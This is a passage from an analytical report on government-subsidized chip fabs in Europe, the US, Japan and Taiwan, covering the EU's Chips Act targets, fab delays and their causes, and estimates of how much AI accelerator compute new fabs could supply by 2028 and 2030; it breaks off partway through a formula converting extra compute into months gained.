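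Better design accounts for part of the gap, so a new accelerator on 12 nm could beat the V100. But it would still have only about a quarter as many transistors per square millimeter, and no buyer with access to 3 nm chips would choose it for a large data center.

### Ireland: a partial exception

Europe has one fab at roughly the leading edge, Intel's Fab 34 in Leixlip, near Dublin. It began volume production on the Intel 4 process in September 2023 and later added Intel 3, an improved version. Both processes are roughly in the same class as TSMC's 5 nm process and use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

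The European Chips Act did not pay for the construction of Fab 34. Intel started building the fab in 2019, and the Act took effect only days before production began. Fab 34 therefore provides little evidence about whether European subsidies can bring leading-edge production to the EU.

Some of its output probably goes into AI servers. Intel makes the computing dies of its Xeon 6 server processors on the Intel 3 process, in Ireland and Oregon, and Nvidia uses a Xeon 6 in its DGX B300 server to manage eight accelerators. But Intel had TSMC make the dies for Gaudi 3, an accelerator Intel designed in the same period.

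Fab 34 could in principle make accelerators for other companies, but those companies would have to redesign their chips, as they would for 18A, and Fab 34's process is older. Like Intel's Arizona fabs, it is more likely to contribute by making more Xeons.

### Why Europe will miss its 20% target

By 2030, the EU aims to make at least 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors" by value, according to the Council of the European Union. That would be about double its current share.

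The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) called the target overly ambitious and judged that the EU was "highly unlikely" to reach it. The auditors said the Commission controls little of the money, so the outcome depends on national governments and private companies. They also cited a July 2024 Commission forecast that the EU's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, according to EUbusiness. Intel paused Magdeburg two months after the forecast, so even 11.7% may be too high. The auditors warned that the failure of a single large project could set back the whole sector.

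The AI boom has since made the target harder to reach. World chip sales were $796 billion in 2025 and could rise 90% in 2026, mainly because of AI infrastructure and memory, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). At that rate, a region whose sales stayed flat would fall from a 10% share to about 5% in one year.

The briefing also forecasts that AI-related chips will make up over 70% of the market by 2030. If Europe sold none of those, it would need two-thirds of the remaining market to reach its 20% target. That is an extreme case, since AI data centers also use power chips and other parts that European companies make, but it shows why Europe can't reach the target with car chips alone.

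The published shares also measure different things. The figure of less than 10% in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. It therefore excludes Intel's Irish output, and would exclude most of Dresden's if that is credited to TSMC, although the target itself refers to production in Europe.

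### The revised Chips Act and its AI fab

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act on June 3, 2026. Its review of the 2023 Act found over €52 billion of public and private investment in production facilities. It also found that Europe's dependence on foreign chips had not materially decreased, because major projects had been lost or delayed.

The new proposal gives the "highest priority" to a plant for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors. The plant would be the first in the EU to combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging on one site. The Commission wrote that pilot production "could be envisaged in the period 2030-2033". A pilot line makes test wafers and small batches, so volume supply would come later.

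Agence Europe puts the cost at about €30 billion, out of €120 billion that the Commission hopes to raise for chips by 2035. At the Taiwanese building costs cited for Kumamoto, €30 billion would pay for capacity of roughly 56,000–75,000 wafers a month. A new company would get less capacity for the same money, and the Commission hasn't published a planned capacity.

Almost everything else about the fab is undecided:

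- **Node.** Plans seen by Bloomberg mentioned 3 nm chips, according to Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*. Politico's sources described another option, a "1 nm" fab in Germany by 2035, according to Antena 3's *Europa intră în cursa pentru AI*.
- **Operator.** The Commission has discussed the idea with imec, a Belgian research center, and SPRIND, a German innovation agency. Neither manufactures chips in volume.
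- **Money.** The EU can use existing research programs until its next budget starts in 2028. After that the Commission wants to pay from a general competitiveness fund, while the EU's regions want a separate chip budget.
- **Law.** Parliament and the member states hope to agree on the text by the second quarter of 2027, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). On December 4 the Commission was still urging them to move quickly.

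The choice of operator matters most for the schedule. Income Magazine reports that the draft plans would let the Commission bar non-EU companies from some strategic projects involving several member states. Doing so here would exclude TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Europe would have to start a company like Rapidus, which some officials have suggested as a model.

Such a company would have some research to build on. Imec received €700 million of EU money for next-generation chips, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) list a pilot line in its field, logic smaller than 2 nm, among five already partly in operation. But Rapidus has struggled even with IBM's research.

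Customers may be even harder to find. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists weak demand for advanced chips made in the EU among the problems the Commission identified. European chip designers earn less than 1% of the industry's design revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Europe to invest €525 million in chip startups*. The Commission hopes that new European data centers will create demand, but data center operators usually buy finished accelerators from American designers, who choose the fab.

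### If a European fab were approved in 2027

The table starts from July 2027, which would be an early date for approval. The new law might only just be in place by then, and the Dresden project took a year from announcement to approval. The table applies three lead times: Exyte's 34 months for a European fab, Dresden's planned 40 months, and Wei's five to seven years for a new process, which includes the ramp. The first two rows add the usual one to two years for the ramp.

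| Fab approved in July 2027 | Start of production | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Existing process, Exyte's estimate | May 2030 | May 2031 to May 2032 |
| Existing process, Dresden's pace | November 2030 | November 2031 to November 2032 |
| New process | Not estimated separately | July 2032 to July 2034 |

A new fab could realistically reach full output in 2031 at the earliest, and only if TSMC, Samsung or Intel brings a process that already works. If the Commission approved a fab in January 2027, full output could come in November 2030, but no company has proposed a fab that the Commission could approve that soon.

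The Commission's dates imply a longer wait. Rapidus plans to take 30 to 35 months from starting its pilot line to making standard chips in volume. At that pace, pilot production between 2030 and 2033 would lead to volume production between mid-2032 and late 2036.

### Was Europe wrong to build for carmakers?

Defenders of Europe's approach say its fabs should serve its existing industries. In December 2026 the Committee of the Regions, an advisory EU body, argued against focusing only on nodes below 5 nm. It said Europe's established strengths were the best protection for its key industries. The committee's rapporteur represents Saxony, the state that includes Dresden, so he has a local interest in this view.

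In late 2025 a dispute interrupted exports of simple chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, and some European manufacturers had to suspend production. A 2 nm fab would not have helped them, and Dresden wouldn't have replaced many of the missing parts either, since Nexperia mostly makes transistors, diodes and other basic components. The episode still supports the case for the Dresden plant, because the lack of even a cheap chip can stop a car plant, and carmakers need a secure supply of many kinds of older chips.

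The defenders also argue that Europe already has leverage over AI chip supply through the equipment it makes. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need for their leading-edge nodes. Its machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Without these companies, none of the leading-edge fabs in Arizona, Texas or Japan could open.

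This gives Europe influence over who can build fabs, but it doesn't supply European AI companies with chips. Cutting off a customer such as TSMC would also reduce Europe's own supply of accelerators. Europe shares control of the technology with the US. ASML makes the light source in San Diego, and the Dutch government has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019 under US pressure.

For AI before 2030, ASML's output matters more than any fab Europe could still approve. Chipmaking tools are already scarce, so an extra EUV machine delivered in 2028 could go into a ready cleanroom in Taiwan or Arizona and help make accelerator wafers within about a year. A European fab approved in 2027 would still be under construction.

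## What sped up or delayed the projects

Companies have mostly opened fabs close to schedule when they had buyers for the chips and a process that already worked in another fab. The fabs delayed by three years or more all lacked buyers, including one that was over 90% built. The table covers the subsidized fabs that companies have committed to, plus Magdeburg. It measures each delay from the first production date the company gave.

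| Fab | Announced | First production date | Current or actual date | Slip in years | Node | Can it make accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 2020 | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0 | 4 nm | Yes |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | ½ to 1¾ | 3 nm | Yes |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2024 | By the end of the decade | 2028 or 2029 (estimate) | 0 | 2 nm | Yes |
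| TSMC Arizona, fabs 4 and 5 | 2025 | None | None | – | 2 nm or newer (fab 5 unconfirmed) | Yes |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 | About 1 | 18A | In principle |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | 2021 | 2024 | End of 2028 | About 4 | Unconfirmed | In principle |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2022 | 2025 | 2030–2031 | 5–6 | Unconfirmed | In principle |
| Intel Ohio, second fab | 2022 | 2025 | 2032 | About 7 | Unconfirmed | In principle |
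| Samsung Taylor, first fab | 2021 | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2027 | About 3 | 2 nm, originally 4 nm | In principle |
| Samsung Taylor, second fab | By 2024 | 2030 (given in 2026) | 2030 | 0 | 2 nm or newer | In principle |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 1 | 2021 | December 2024 | Late 2024 | 0 | 22–28 nm | No |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | 2024 | Late 2027 | December 2028 | About 1 | 3 nm, originally 6–40 nm | Yes |
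| Rapidus, Chitose | 2022 | 2027 | By March 2028, AI chips later | 0–1, longer for AI chips | 2 nm | In principle |
| TSMC Dresden | 2023 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | 0 | 12–28 nm | No |
| Intel Magdeburg | 2022 | 2027 | Cancelled | – | 20A or newer | – |

"Yes" marks TSMC processes that accelerator designers already use or will probably move to. "In principle" means the process should be advanced enough, but no company has publicly confirmed a volume order for data center accelerators there.

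All of TSMC's fabs with announced dates are within two years of their original dates, while every delay of three years or more is at an Intel or Samsung fab. Overoptimistic promises explain little of this difference. In November 2021, Samsung planned to reach production in Taylor in 32 to 37 months, only one to six months less than Exyte's estimate for a US fab.

### Customers, process and cash

| Project | Buyers for the output | Process proven in another fab | Company could pay | Result |
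|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fabs 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | First on time, second late but speeding up |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1 and Dresden | Yes, some are shareholders | Yes | Yes | On schedule |
| TSMC Kumamoto 2, as a car chip fab | Weak demand | Yes | Yes | Postponed |
| Samsung Taylor, before July 2025 | No | Yes, for 4 nm | Yes | Stalled |
| Samsung Taylor, since July 2025 | Tesla | Only since 2025, in Korea | Yes | Moving |
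| Intel Fab 52 | Intel itself | No | With difficulty | About a year late |
| Intel Ohio | No large outside customer | No | Not in 2024–2025 | 5–7 years late |
| Intel Magdeburg | No large outside customer | No | No | Cancelled |
| Rapidus | No volume customer | No | Mostly the state | AI chips postponed |

Customer demand is the clearest difference between the projects that are moving and those that have stalled. Samsung had plenty of money and a nearly finished building in Taylor, but had not installed most of the tools. Tesla signed a contract in July 2025, and nine months later Samsung held a ceremony to mark the arrival of equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production*. The site, owner and federal award were the same before and after the contract.

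A single customer, Tesla, was enough to move Samsung's Taylor fab forward, even though it had not promised to fill the fab. Samsung's goal for Taylor is about 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. At plausible wafer prices, Tesla's contract guarantees only 14–22% of that. CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) reports that Broadcom and Arm have also booked capacity, though neither has confirmed it.

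TSMC's second Kumamoto fab also got a firm date when demand changed. In January 2026 Wei still said its schedule would depend on customers and the market. Three weeks later he announced the switch to 3 nm, and by March the company had committed to 2028. In January Wei also said the Dresden fab's schedule would depend on customers and the market, so its 2027 date may be less firm than it looks.

Intel slowed its Ohio site when it was short of cash, but it has not moved the opening date forward since raising $23 billion. New Albany's mayor said in August 2026 that Intel had been open about its "need to get customers lined up", according to the Ohio public radio station WYSU. A county commissioner there said the equipment takes about two years to arrive, so even a large order placed tomorrow would not lead to chips quickly.

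Demand and a working process are hard to separate, however, because customers avoid a fab with poor yields. Press reports blamed Taylor's long halt on both yield problems and a lack of customers. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) reports that analysts put the yield at roughly 50% when Samsung began making its own 2 nm phone processors in September 2025. Samsung now has Tesla as a customer, but the process still affects the schedule. Tom's Hardware reports that a delayed engineering run on the 2 nm line has set Tesla's AI6 chip back by about six months.

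The sample is also very small. The table has 15 rows, but four companies made all the decisions. TSMC nearly always had all three of customers, a proven process and cash, so its record can't show which mattered most. Only Taylor and the original plan for Kumamoto 2 come close to showing what happens when a company has cash and a proven process but too little demand.

Rapidus is the main exception. It has kept building without a single volume order because the Japanese government pays most of the bills. Public money can replace customers only during construction, because the fab will later need their orders to run enough wafers to improve its yield.

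### Permits, labor and the timing of payments

Permits and labor shortages have delayed these projects by months rather than years. Intel started Fabs 52 and 62 together on the same campus, yet they will open about three years apart. Permits and a shortage of builders cannot easily explain that gap, because both fabs deal with the same local authorities and draw on the same pool of workers.

The consulting firm McKinsey similarly says that permitting adds only a few months, because companies can do much of it alongside construction. But it finds that US and European fabs typically take 8 to 12 months longer than Taiwanese ones to get from groundbreaking to first production, mainly because of shorter working hours and stricter rules. That comparison is for 28 nm plants, and leading-edge fabs are more complicated.

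Permits and labor still mattered at times in Arizona. TSMC broke ground on fab 3 within hours of receiving its permit, so it had probably been waiting for the permit. At fab 1, a shortage of skilled installers led TSMC to announce a delay of about a year, though it made up most of the lost time.

The timing of government decisions has affected when some projects started. Intel appears to have delayed its Ohio groundbreaking in 2022 to pressure Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *Intel once again delays its long-awaited Ohio chip fabrication facilities*. Intel broke ground the month after the Act became law. In Dresden, TSMC waited a year for the European Commission to approve the aid and broke ground on the day it was approved.

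Late grant payments explain much less of the delay. ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio* reports that at least $1.5 billion of Intel's federal grant was meant for Ohio. That is about 5% of the $28 billion cost of the two fabs, so paying it all at once would not have funded them. In August 2025, the government paid Intel the rest of the grant early in return for shares, but Intel did not bring the Ohio opening forward.

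### What did the subsidies change?

A subsidy can lead a company to build a fab that nobody would otherwise build, to build one sooner, or to build one in a different country. Only the first two add to the world's supply of AI chips, and economists and auditors have produced little evidence on the size of each effect.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that the Commission had prepared the Chips Act without an impact assessment and had incomplete information on what national aid contributed to EU goals. The report concluded that private companies mainly drive investment decisions, but it did not estimate what those companies would have done without aid.

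**New fabs.** Rapidus almost certainly would not exist without subsidies, since private investors have put in only a sixteenth as much as the state. TSMC probably would not have built its Dresden fab in Germany without them. McKinsey modeled a 28 nm fab in Germany and found that aid similar to Dresden's, about half the investment, would cut the average cost of a wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan. TSMC could have made the same chips elsewhere, so the aid may have changed the fab's location without adding to the world's chipmaking capacity.

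More generous aid has not reliably led to a working fab. Germany offered to cover about a third of the cost of Intel's Magdeburg project, but Intel cancelled it. The US grant to TSMC, when awarded, covered about 10% of the company's planned spending in Arizona, and fab 1 there opened on its original date.

Subsidies probably led companies to put up some fab buildings earlier, but seldom to install the tools earlier. TSMC began its second Arizona fab before the 3 nm shortage, and Samsung built its Taylor fab before it had a customer. Both companies expected federal help. The building is a fairly small part of a fab's cost but takes a long time to construct, so a company that already has one can respond faster when demand arrives. Having the building saved Samsung roughly 9 to 14 months in Taylor. It's impossible to say how much of that was due to the subsidy, because both companies also expected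 demand to grow.

TSMC could have paid for its fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona itself, so the subsidies there have probably changed mainly where it builds. The same fabs might have opened sooner in Taiwan.

But Taiwan may not have enough electricity and land for all of them. In Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), Wei said he was concerned about whether the island would have enough electricity for TSMC's expansion, and the economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry. Getting land can also take years. On December 3, 2026, officials announced approval of an extension to the Longtan science park after a three-year delay, and they expect to have the land only by the end of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site. When TSMC is short of sites or cleanrooms at home, a fab in Arizona adds capacity instead of just moving it.

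TSMC credits customers for its faster pace in 2026. Wei said American clients had urged the company to bring fab 2 forward from 2028. In October he repeated that they had asked for more US capacity, and added only that the government had provided "necessary assistance", in Focus Taiwan's paraphrase.

The timing supports this account. TSMC signed its federal award in November 2024 with a 2028 date for fab 2, and changed the date only when 3 nm wafers ran short. It was also adding 3 nm capacity in Taiwan, where the US subsidies don't apply. Congress raised the tax credit in 2025, but fab 2 could qualify for it whether it opened in 2027 or 2028.

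Wei's explanation accounts less well for where TSMC is building, because customers who need wafers quickly should prefer Taiwan, where TSMC builds faster. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that TSMC would commit to at least five Arizona fabs as part of talks to cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Wei did not respond directly. TSMC also has a reason to play down political pressure, since its shareholders and Taiwan's government would rather hear that it expands abroad for commercial reasons.

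### A faster fab in Tainan

TSMC's newest 3 nm fab in Taiwan has no US, European or Japanese subsidies, so it can be compared with the subsidized projects. Wei announced it on October 15, 2026, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. He said the reason was strong demand that customers expected to last for years. The project probably began almost a year before the announcement, so the 15 to 20 months between announcement and production understates how long the fab will take.

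| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | TSMC asks Tainan's city government for land |
| February 2026 | TSMC's plans go online for environmental review |
| March 2026 | The city secures the land |
| June 9, 2026 | TSMC and the city sign a 50-year land agreement |
| By November 2026 | Construction under way |
| First half of 2028 | Volume production planned |

The city's mayor gave the land dates in 聯合新聞網's *南科整地 迎台積2奈米廠*. Chang and Kao (2026) reported in March, in *TSMC aims to complete new Tainan fab in 2028 amid AI-driven expansion*, that construction would start later in the year. If construction began between June and November, TSMC plans to reach production 14 to 24 months after groundbreaking and 25 to 31 months after the request for land. Its third Arizona fab should take 38 to 41 months from groundbreaking to production.

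This may not be the same fab. Officials first described the plant on this land as a 2 nm fab, and the city still did so in October. In November, 聯合新聞網 called it a 3 nm fab. TSMC may have changed the node, as it did in Kumamoto. If the October announcement refers to another site, its construction date is unknown.

Taiwan's authorities also helped, mostly by shortening the preparation. Unlike a cash grant, which makes a fab cheaper, a prepared site takes months off the schedule. Tainan had planned industrial land around its science park before TSMC asked for it, and in October the city promised help with water, electricity and permits.

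### Terafab: demand and money without a proven process

Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX, has buyers because Musk's own companies want the chips, but it has no manufacturing process of its own. This is almost the reverse of Taylor's position before 2025. Musk announced the project in March 2026. According to Observer, he said on an October call that he was targeting a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but acknowledged considerable uncertainty.

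Public support has played a small part in SpaceX's Texas chip plant so far. Texas has offered a $30 million grant, less than 0.2% of the initial investment of more than $16.8 billion, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*. Local school districts have also moved to approve tax agreements, and Grimes County scheduled a hearing on a property tax cut. The county's notice put the cost at $55 billion for the first phases and $119 billion in total, according to البيان's *ماسك يعتزم استثمار 55 مليار دولار لبناء مصنع للرقائق الإلكترونية*.

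The state's announcement mentions no federal grant. If the entire initial investment qualified and construction began by the end of 2026, the federal tax credit could be worth up to $5.9 billion, far more than the Texas grant.

When asked about the project in April, Wei said there were "no shortcuts" in contract chipmaking. He usually estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build if things go smoothly, according to 聯合新聞網. On that estimate, construction would end between March 2028 and March 2029, counting from the March 2026 announcement. Musk's production date is therefore possible by Wei's estimate, but the estimate is for companies that already have a working process.

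Terafab would have to get a proven manufacturing process from another company. Intel has joined as a manufacturing partner, but it plans high-volume production on its 14A process only in 2028, so Terafab could not copy a mature version by then. TSMC has a proven process and is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's space. TSMC is short of cleanrooms, so this could help it, but its CEO, C.C. Wei, insists that "the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*). Musk has offered only to sublease part of the building. Even if Terafab starts production on time, it would reach full output between mid-2029 and the end of 2030 if it ramped up at a normal pace.

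## How much AI compute the new fabs could supply by 2028 and 2030

In a middle estimate, fabs in the US and Japan will make 6–7% of the world's logic wafers for AI accelerators in 2028 and about 14% in 2030. New fabs in Europe will make none. If all of those wafers added to world supply rather than replacing wafers made elsewhere, the world's AI compute would be about three weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be in 2028, and less than two months ahead in 2030. The range around these estimates is wide, mainly because nobody knows how much of the fabs' output AI companies will get.

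The estimate multiplies five numbers for each fab:

accelerators per year = 12 × wafers per month at full output × average share of the ramp completed × share of wafers used for accelerators × accelerators per wafer

### Accelerators per wafer

Chiam and colleagues' estimate of how many extra Rubin GPUs Nvidia could get from smartphone wafers implies 6.4 GPUs per wafer. They estimate that Google could get 1.5 million of its smaller TPU v7 chips from a quarter of those wafers, which works out to about 14 chips per wafer.

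Epoch AI's formula gives a higher number of Rubin GPUs per wafer. It multiplies the number of dies that fit on a wafer by the share that work and the share that survive packaging. A wafer has room for 30 two-die GPUs, so Epoch AI's die yields of 50–85% and packaging yields of up to 99% give 14 to 25 GPUs.

Chiam and colleagues don't explain their lower figure. They may have included the 3 nm server processors and networking chips that go into a Rubin system. If so, each wafer would supply the silicon for 6.4 complete systems. The figure is best used as a low case. A fab making 25,000 wafers a month, all for Rubin, would supply 1.9 million GPUs a year at 6.4 per wafer and 4.5 million at 15 per wafer, if packaging and HBM were available.

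### Wafers and ramps

Of the 50,000 wafers a month planned for Arizona's first two fabs, the estimate assigns 24,000 to fab 1 and 26,000 to fab 2.

Sales figures support the number for fab 1. TSMC's Arizona site had sales of NT$45 billion (about $1.4 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bank of America report summarized in 謝 (2026), *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer, those sales would equal about 25,000 wafers a month. The true number is lower if TSMC charges more for wafers made in Arizona. Industrial Info's *TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

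TSMC has published no capacity for fabs 3, 4 and 5. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which draws on an interview with an unnamed industry expert, puts a standard TSMC fab phase at 25,000 wafers a month and says it usually reaches full output within a year. This section's estimate assumes 25,000 wafers a month for each of the three fabs, but allows one to two years to reach full output because Arizona may be slower than Taiwan.

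We assume output rises in a straight line. If fab 2 starts in August 2027 and takes 18 months to reach full output, it will be at 28% of that level at the start of 2028 and 94% at the end, averaging about 60% for the year.

### Three cases

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1, share of wafers for accelerators | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Arizona fab 2, average output in 2028 | 45% | 60% | 85% |
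| Arizona fab 3, average output in 2028 | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Arizona fab 3, average output in 2030 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Arizona fabs 4 and 5, average output in 2030 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Kumamoto fab 2, wafers a month in 2030 | 4,500 | 5,700 | 12,000 |
| Share for accelerators at Arizona fabs 2–5 and Kumamoto | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Accelerator wafers a month at Intel and Samsung in the US, 2028 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
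| The same, 2030 | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Accelerator wafers a month at Rapidus, 2030 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Arizona fab 2 runs at full output in 2030 in every case. The output percentages follow from each project's estimated start date. The accelerator shares are judgments. Fab 1's shares are low because Apple takes most of its wafers. The middle figure for the newer fabs is 50%, below the 86% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers that Chiam and colleagues forecast AI will use in 2027, because their forecast also counts server processors and networking chips. Some customers also want other products from Arizona, such as the sixth-generation EPYC server processors that AMD plans to make on the 2 nm process there, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

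The Intel and Samsung figures are the least certain, because neither company has said how many accelerator wafers its US fabs will make. They also assume TSMC's yields, which overstates both companies' likely output. The figures exclude the Tesla chips from Samsung's Taylor fab because most will go into cars and robots.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers in 2028, US | 50,000 | 130,000 | 340,000 |
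| Accelerator wafers in 2028, Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerator wafers in 2030, US | 126,000 | 470,000 | 1.16 million |
| Accelerator wafers in 2030, Japan | 14,000 | 34,000 | 127,000 |
| Accelerator wafers in either year, Europe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rubin-size GPUs in 2028, at 6.4 per wafer | 0.3 million | 0.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Rubin-size GPUs in 2028, at 15 per wafer | 0.7 million | 1.9 million | 5.2 million |
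| Rubin-size GPUs in 2030, at 6.4 per wafer | 0.9 million | 3.2 million | 8.2 million |
| Rubin-size GPUs in 2030, at 15 per wafer | 2.1 million | 7.6 million | 19 million |

These are accelerators made from one year's wafers, although those made from the last few months' wafers would ship the following year. The high case depends on every favorable assumption holding, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

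The world added roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 from about 400,000 wafers, or 26 per wafer. If compute per wafer grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 each year, the middle case for 2028 comes to 7 to 14 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, one year's output from Arizona would nearly match all the AI compute installed worldwide at the start of 2026.

The GPUs would also need memory and packaging. At 15 GPUs per wafer and 288 gigabytes of HBM each, the middle case for 2030 needs about 2.2 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI puts the whole HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, which would have bought no more than 2.9 billion gigabytes even at the $12–15 per gigabyte it gives for an older and probably cheaper type. The same wafers would need about 63,000 packaging wafers a month, compared with the 90,000–110,000 that Epoch AI expects TSMC to be able to process worldwide at the end of 2026.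 Both industries will be larger by 2030, but logic chips made in Arizona will compete with those made in Taiwan for their output.

### Shares of world supply

The 600,000 wafers a year announced for Arizona's first two fabs equal 17–19% of the 3.2–3.5 million leading-edge wafers that Epoch AI estimated were used for chips sold in 2025. This percentage may overstate the fabs' future share because it compares their future output with a past total. Epoch AI's newer quarterly figures already add up to 3.8 million wafers for calendar 2025, and TSMC is expanding quickly in Taiwan.

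JPMorgan expects TSMC to add 117,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual annual expansion, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電第4季營收預估538億美元 維持3,300元目標價及20倍本益比*.

By the end of 2026, TSMC should be able to make almost 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 90,000–120,000 at 2 nm, according to 聯合新聞網's *大廠追加訂單 台積電2奈米擴產進度超前 年底月產能上看12萬片*. Its 5 nm lines made about 190,000 a month in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, though TSMC is converting some of them to 3 nm. Together, the three processes come to around 455,000 wafers a month. With JPMorgan's projected additions, TSMC would average about 660,000 a month in 2028. If TSMC has 90–95% of the world's leading-edge output, the world total for that year would be 8.3–8.8 million wafers.

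Other forecasts are harder to use:

- TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) reports that TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm capacity will exceed 400,000 wafers a month by 2028. This looks like a floor. TSMC's own growth plan would take 2 nm alone to 260,000–350,000 by the end of that year.
- SEMI (2025) forecast 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028, but for 7 nm and newer, which includes a lot of capacity that current accelerators don't use. It also made the forecast before most of the recent expansion.

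There is no equally detailed public forecast for 2030. If TSMC keeps adding capacity for 117,000–175,000 wafers a month each year, the world will make roughly 11.5–13 million leading-edge wafers in 2030. Growth of 25% a year from 3.8 million in 2025 gives a similar figure, 11.7 million. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026) forecasts that spending on fab equipment will keep rising through 2029 and fall by 6% in 2030. That drop would come too late to affect 2030 output much.

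The next table covers chips of all kinds in the middle case, using 8.5 million wafers for 2028 and 12 million for 2030. The Intel figures are based on the 30,000 wafers a month that BlueFin estimated for 18A, plus an assumed 25,000 a month from Fab 62 by 2030. The Samsung figures are based on the assumption that Taylor's first fab averages half of its 50,000-wafer goal in 2028 and reaches it by 2030, which would take many more orders than Tesla has guaranteed.

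| New fabs | Wafers in 2028 | Share of world | Wafers in 2030 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, TSMC | 490,000 | 6% | 1.05 million | 9% |
| US, Intel and Samsung | 660,000 | 8% | 1.26 million | 10–11% |
| Japan | Almost none | 0% | 70,000 | 0.6% |
| Europe | None | 0% | None | 0% |

The US total of about 19% in 2030 is close to TrendForce's forecast in I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. But more than half of that 19% comes from Intel and Samsung, and few of their wafers are likely to become accelerators.

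onvista's *Taiwan Semi* (2026), an investment column, says the US will have 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2027. On the numbers above, Arizona would have almost 9% at the end of that year if fab 2 counted at its full planned size. Its actual share of output will be smaller because fab 2 will have only just started.

For AI compute, the relevant total is the number of wafers used for accelerators, not all leading-edge wafers. TSMC expects demand for these to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*, or about 1.8 times a year. Continuing at that rate from 400,000 in 2025 would give 2.4 million in 2028. A steady path to the benchmark of 3.5 million in 2030 would give 1.5 million. With 2 million for 2028 and 3.5 million for 2030, the new fabs' shares are:

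| Share of the world's accelerator wafers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4% | 14% | 37% |

### Why late capacity still counts

AI companies run their models on all the chips they have installed (the stock), while fabs determine how many new ones arrive each year (the flow). When the stock grows quickly, most of it is new. If it grows by a factor of g each year and owners retire few old chips, then the chips added in the last twelve months make up this share of the stock's compute:

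1 − 1/g

If the stock of AI compute triples in a year, from 100 units to 300, then 200 of those units, or two-thirds, are less than a year old.

Ignoring retirements seems reasonable for now. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Owners have little reason to switch off chips they can rent out for more than before. If they did retire many older chips, new chips would make up an even larger share of the stock.

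A fab that opens late can still supply a significant share of the world's AI compute, because the stock is growing so quickly. Suppose a fab supplies 10% of new AI compute, but only from January 2030. If the total stock grows to 2.5 times its size that year, the fab will have supplied 6% of it by the end of December. If the stock grows at the same rate in 2029, chips added in 2029 and 2030 will make up 84% of the total at the end of 2030, so the new fabs' output before 2029 will have little effect on their share.

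The same arithmetic applies to fabs in Taiwan, so it doesn't favor the subsidized fabs. JPMorgan forecasts that TSMC will add capacity for 292,000 wafers a month over 2027 and 2028. Arizona fab 2's capacity of 26,000 would be equal to about 9% of that.

### Converting compute into months

Extra compute can also be expressed as time: how much sooner does the world reach a given level? If the extra compute is a fraction x of what would otherwise exist, the gain is:

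months gained = 12 × ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(g)

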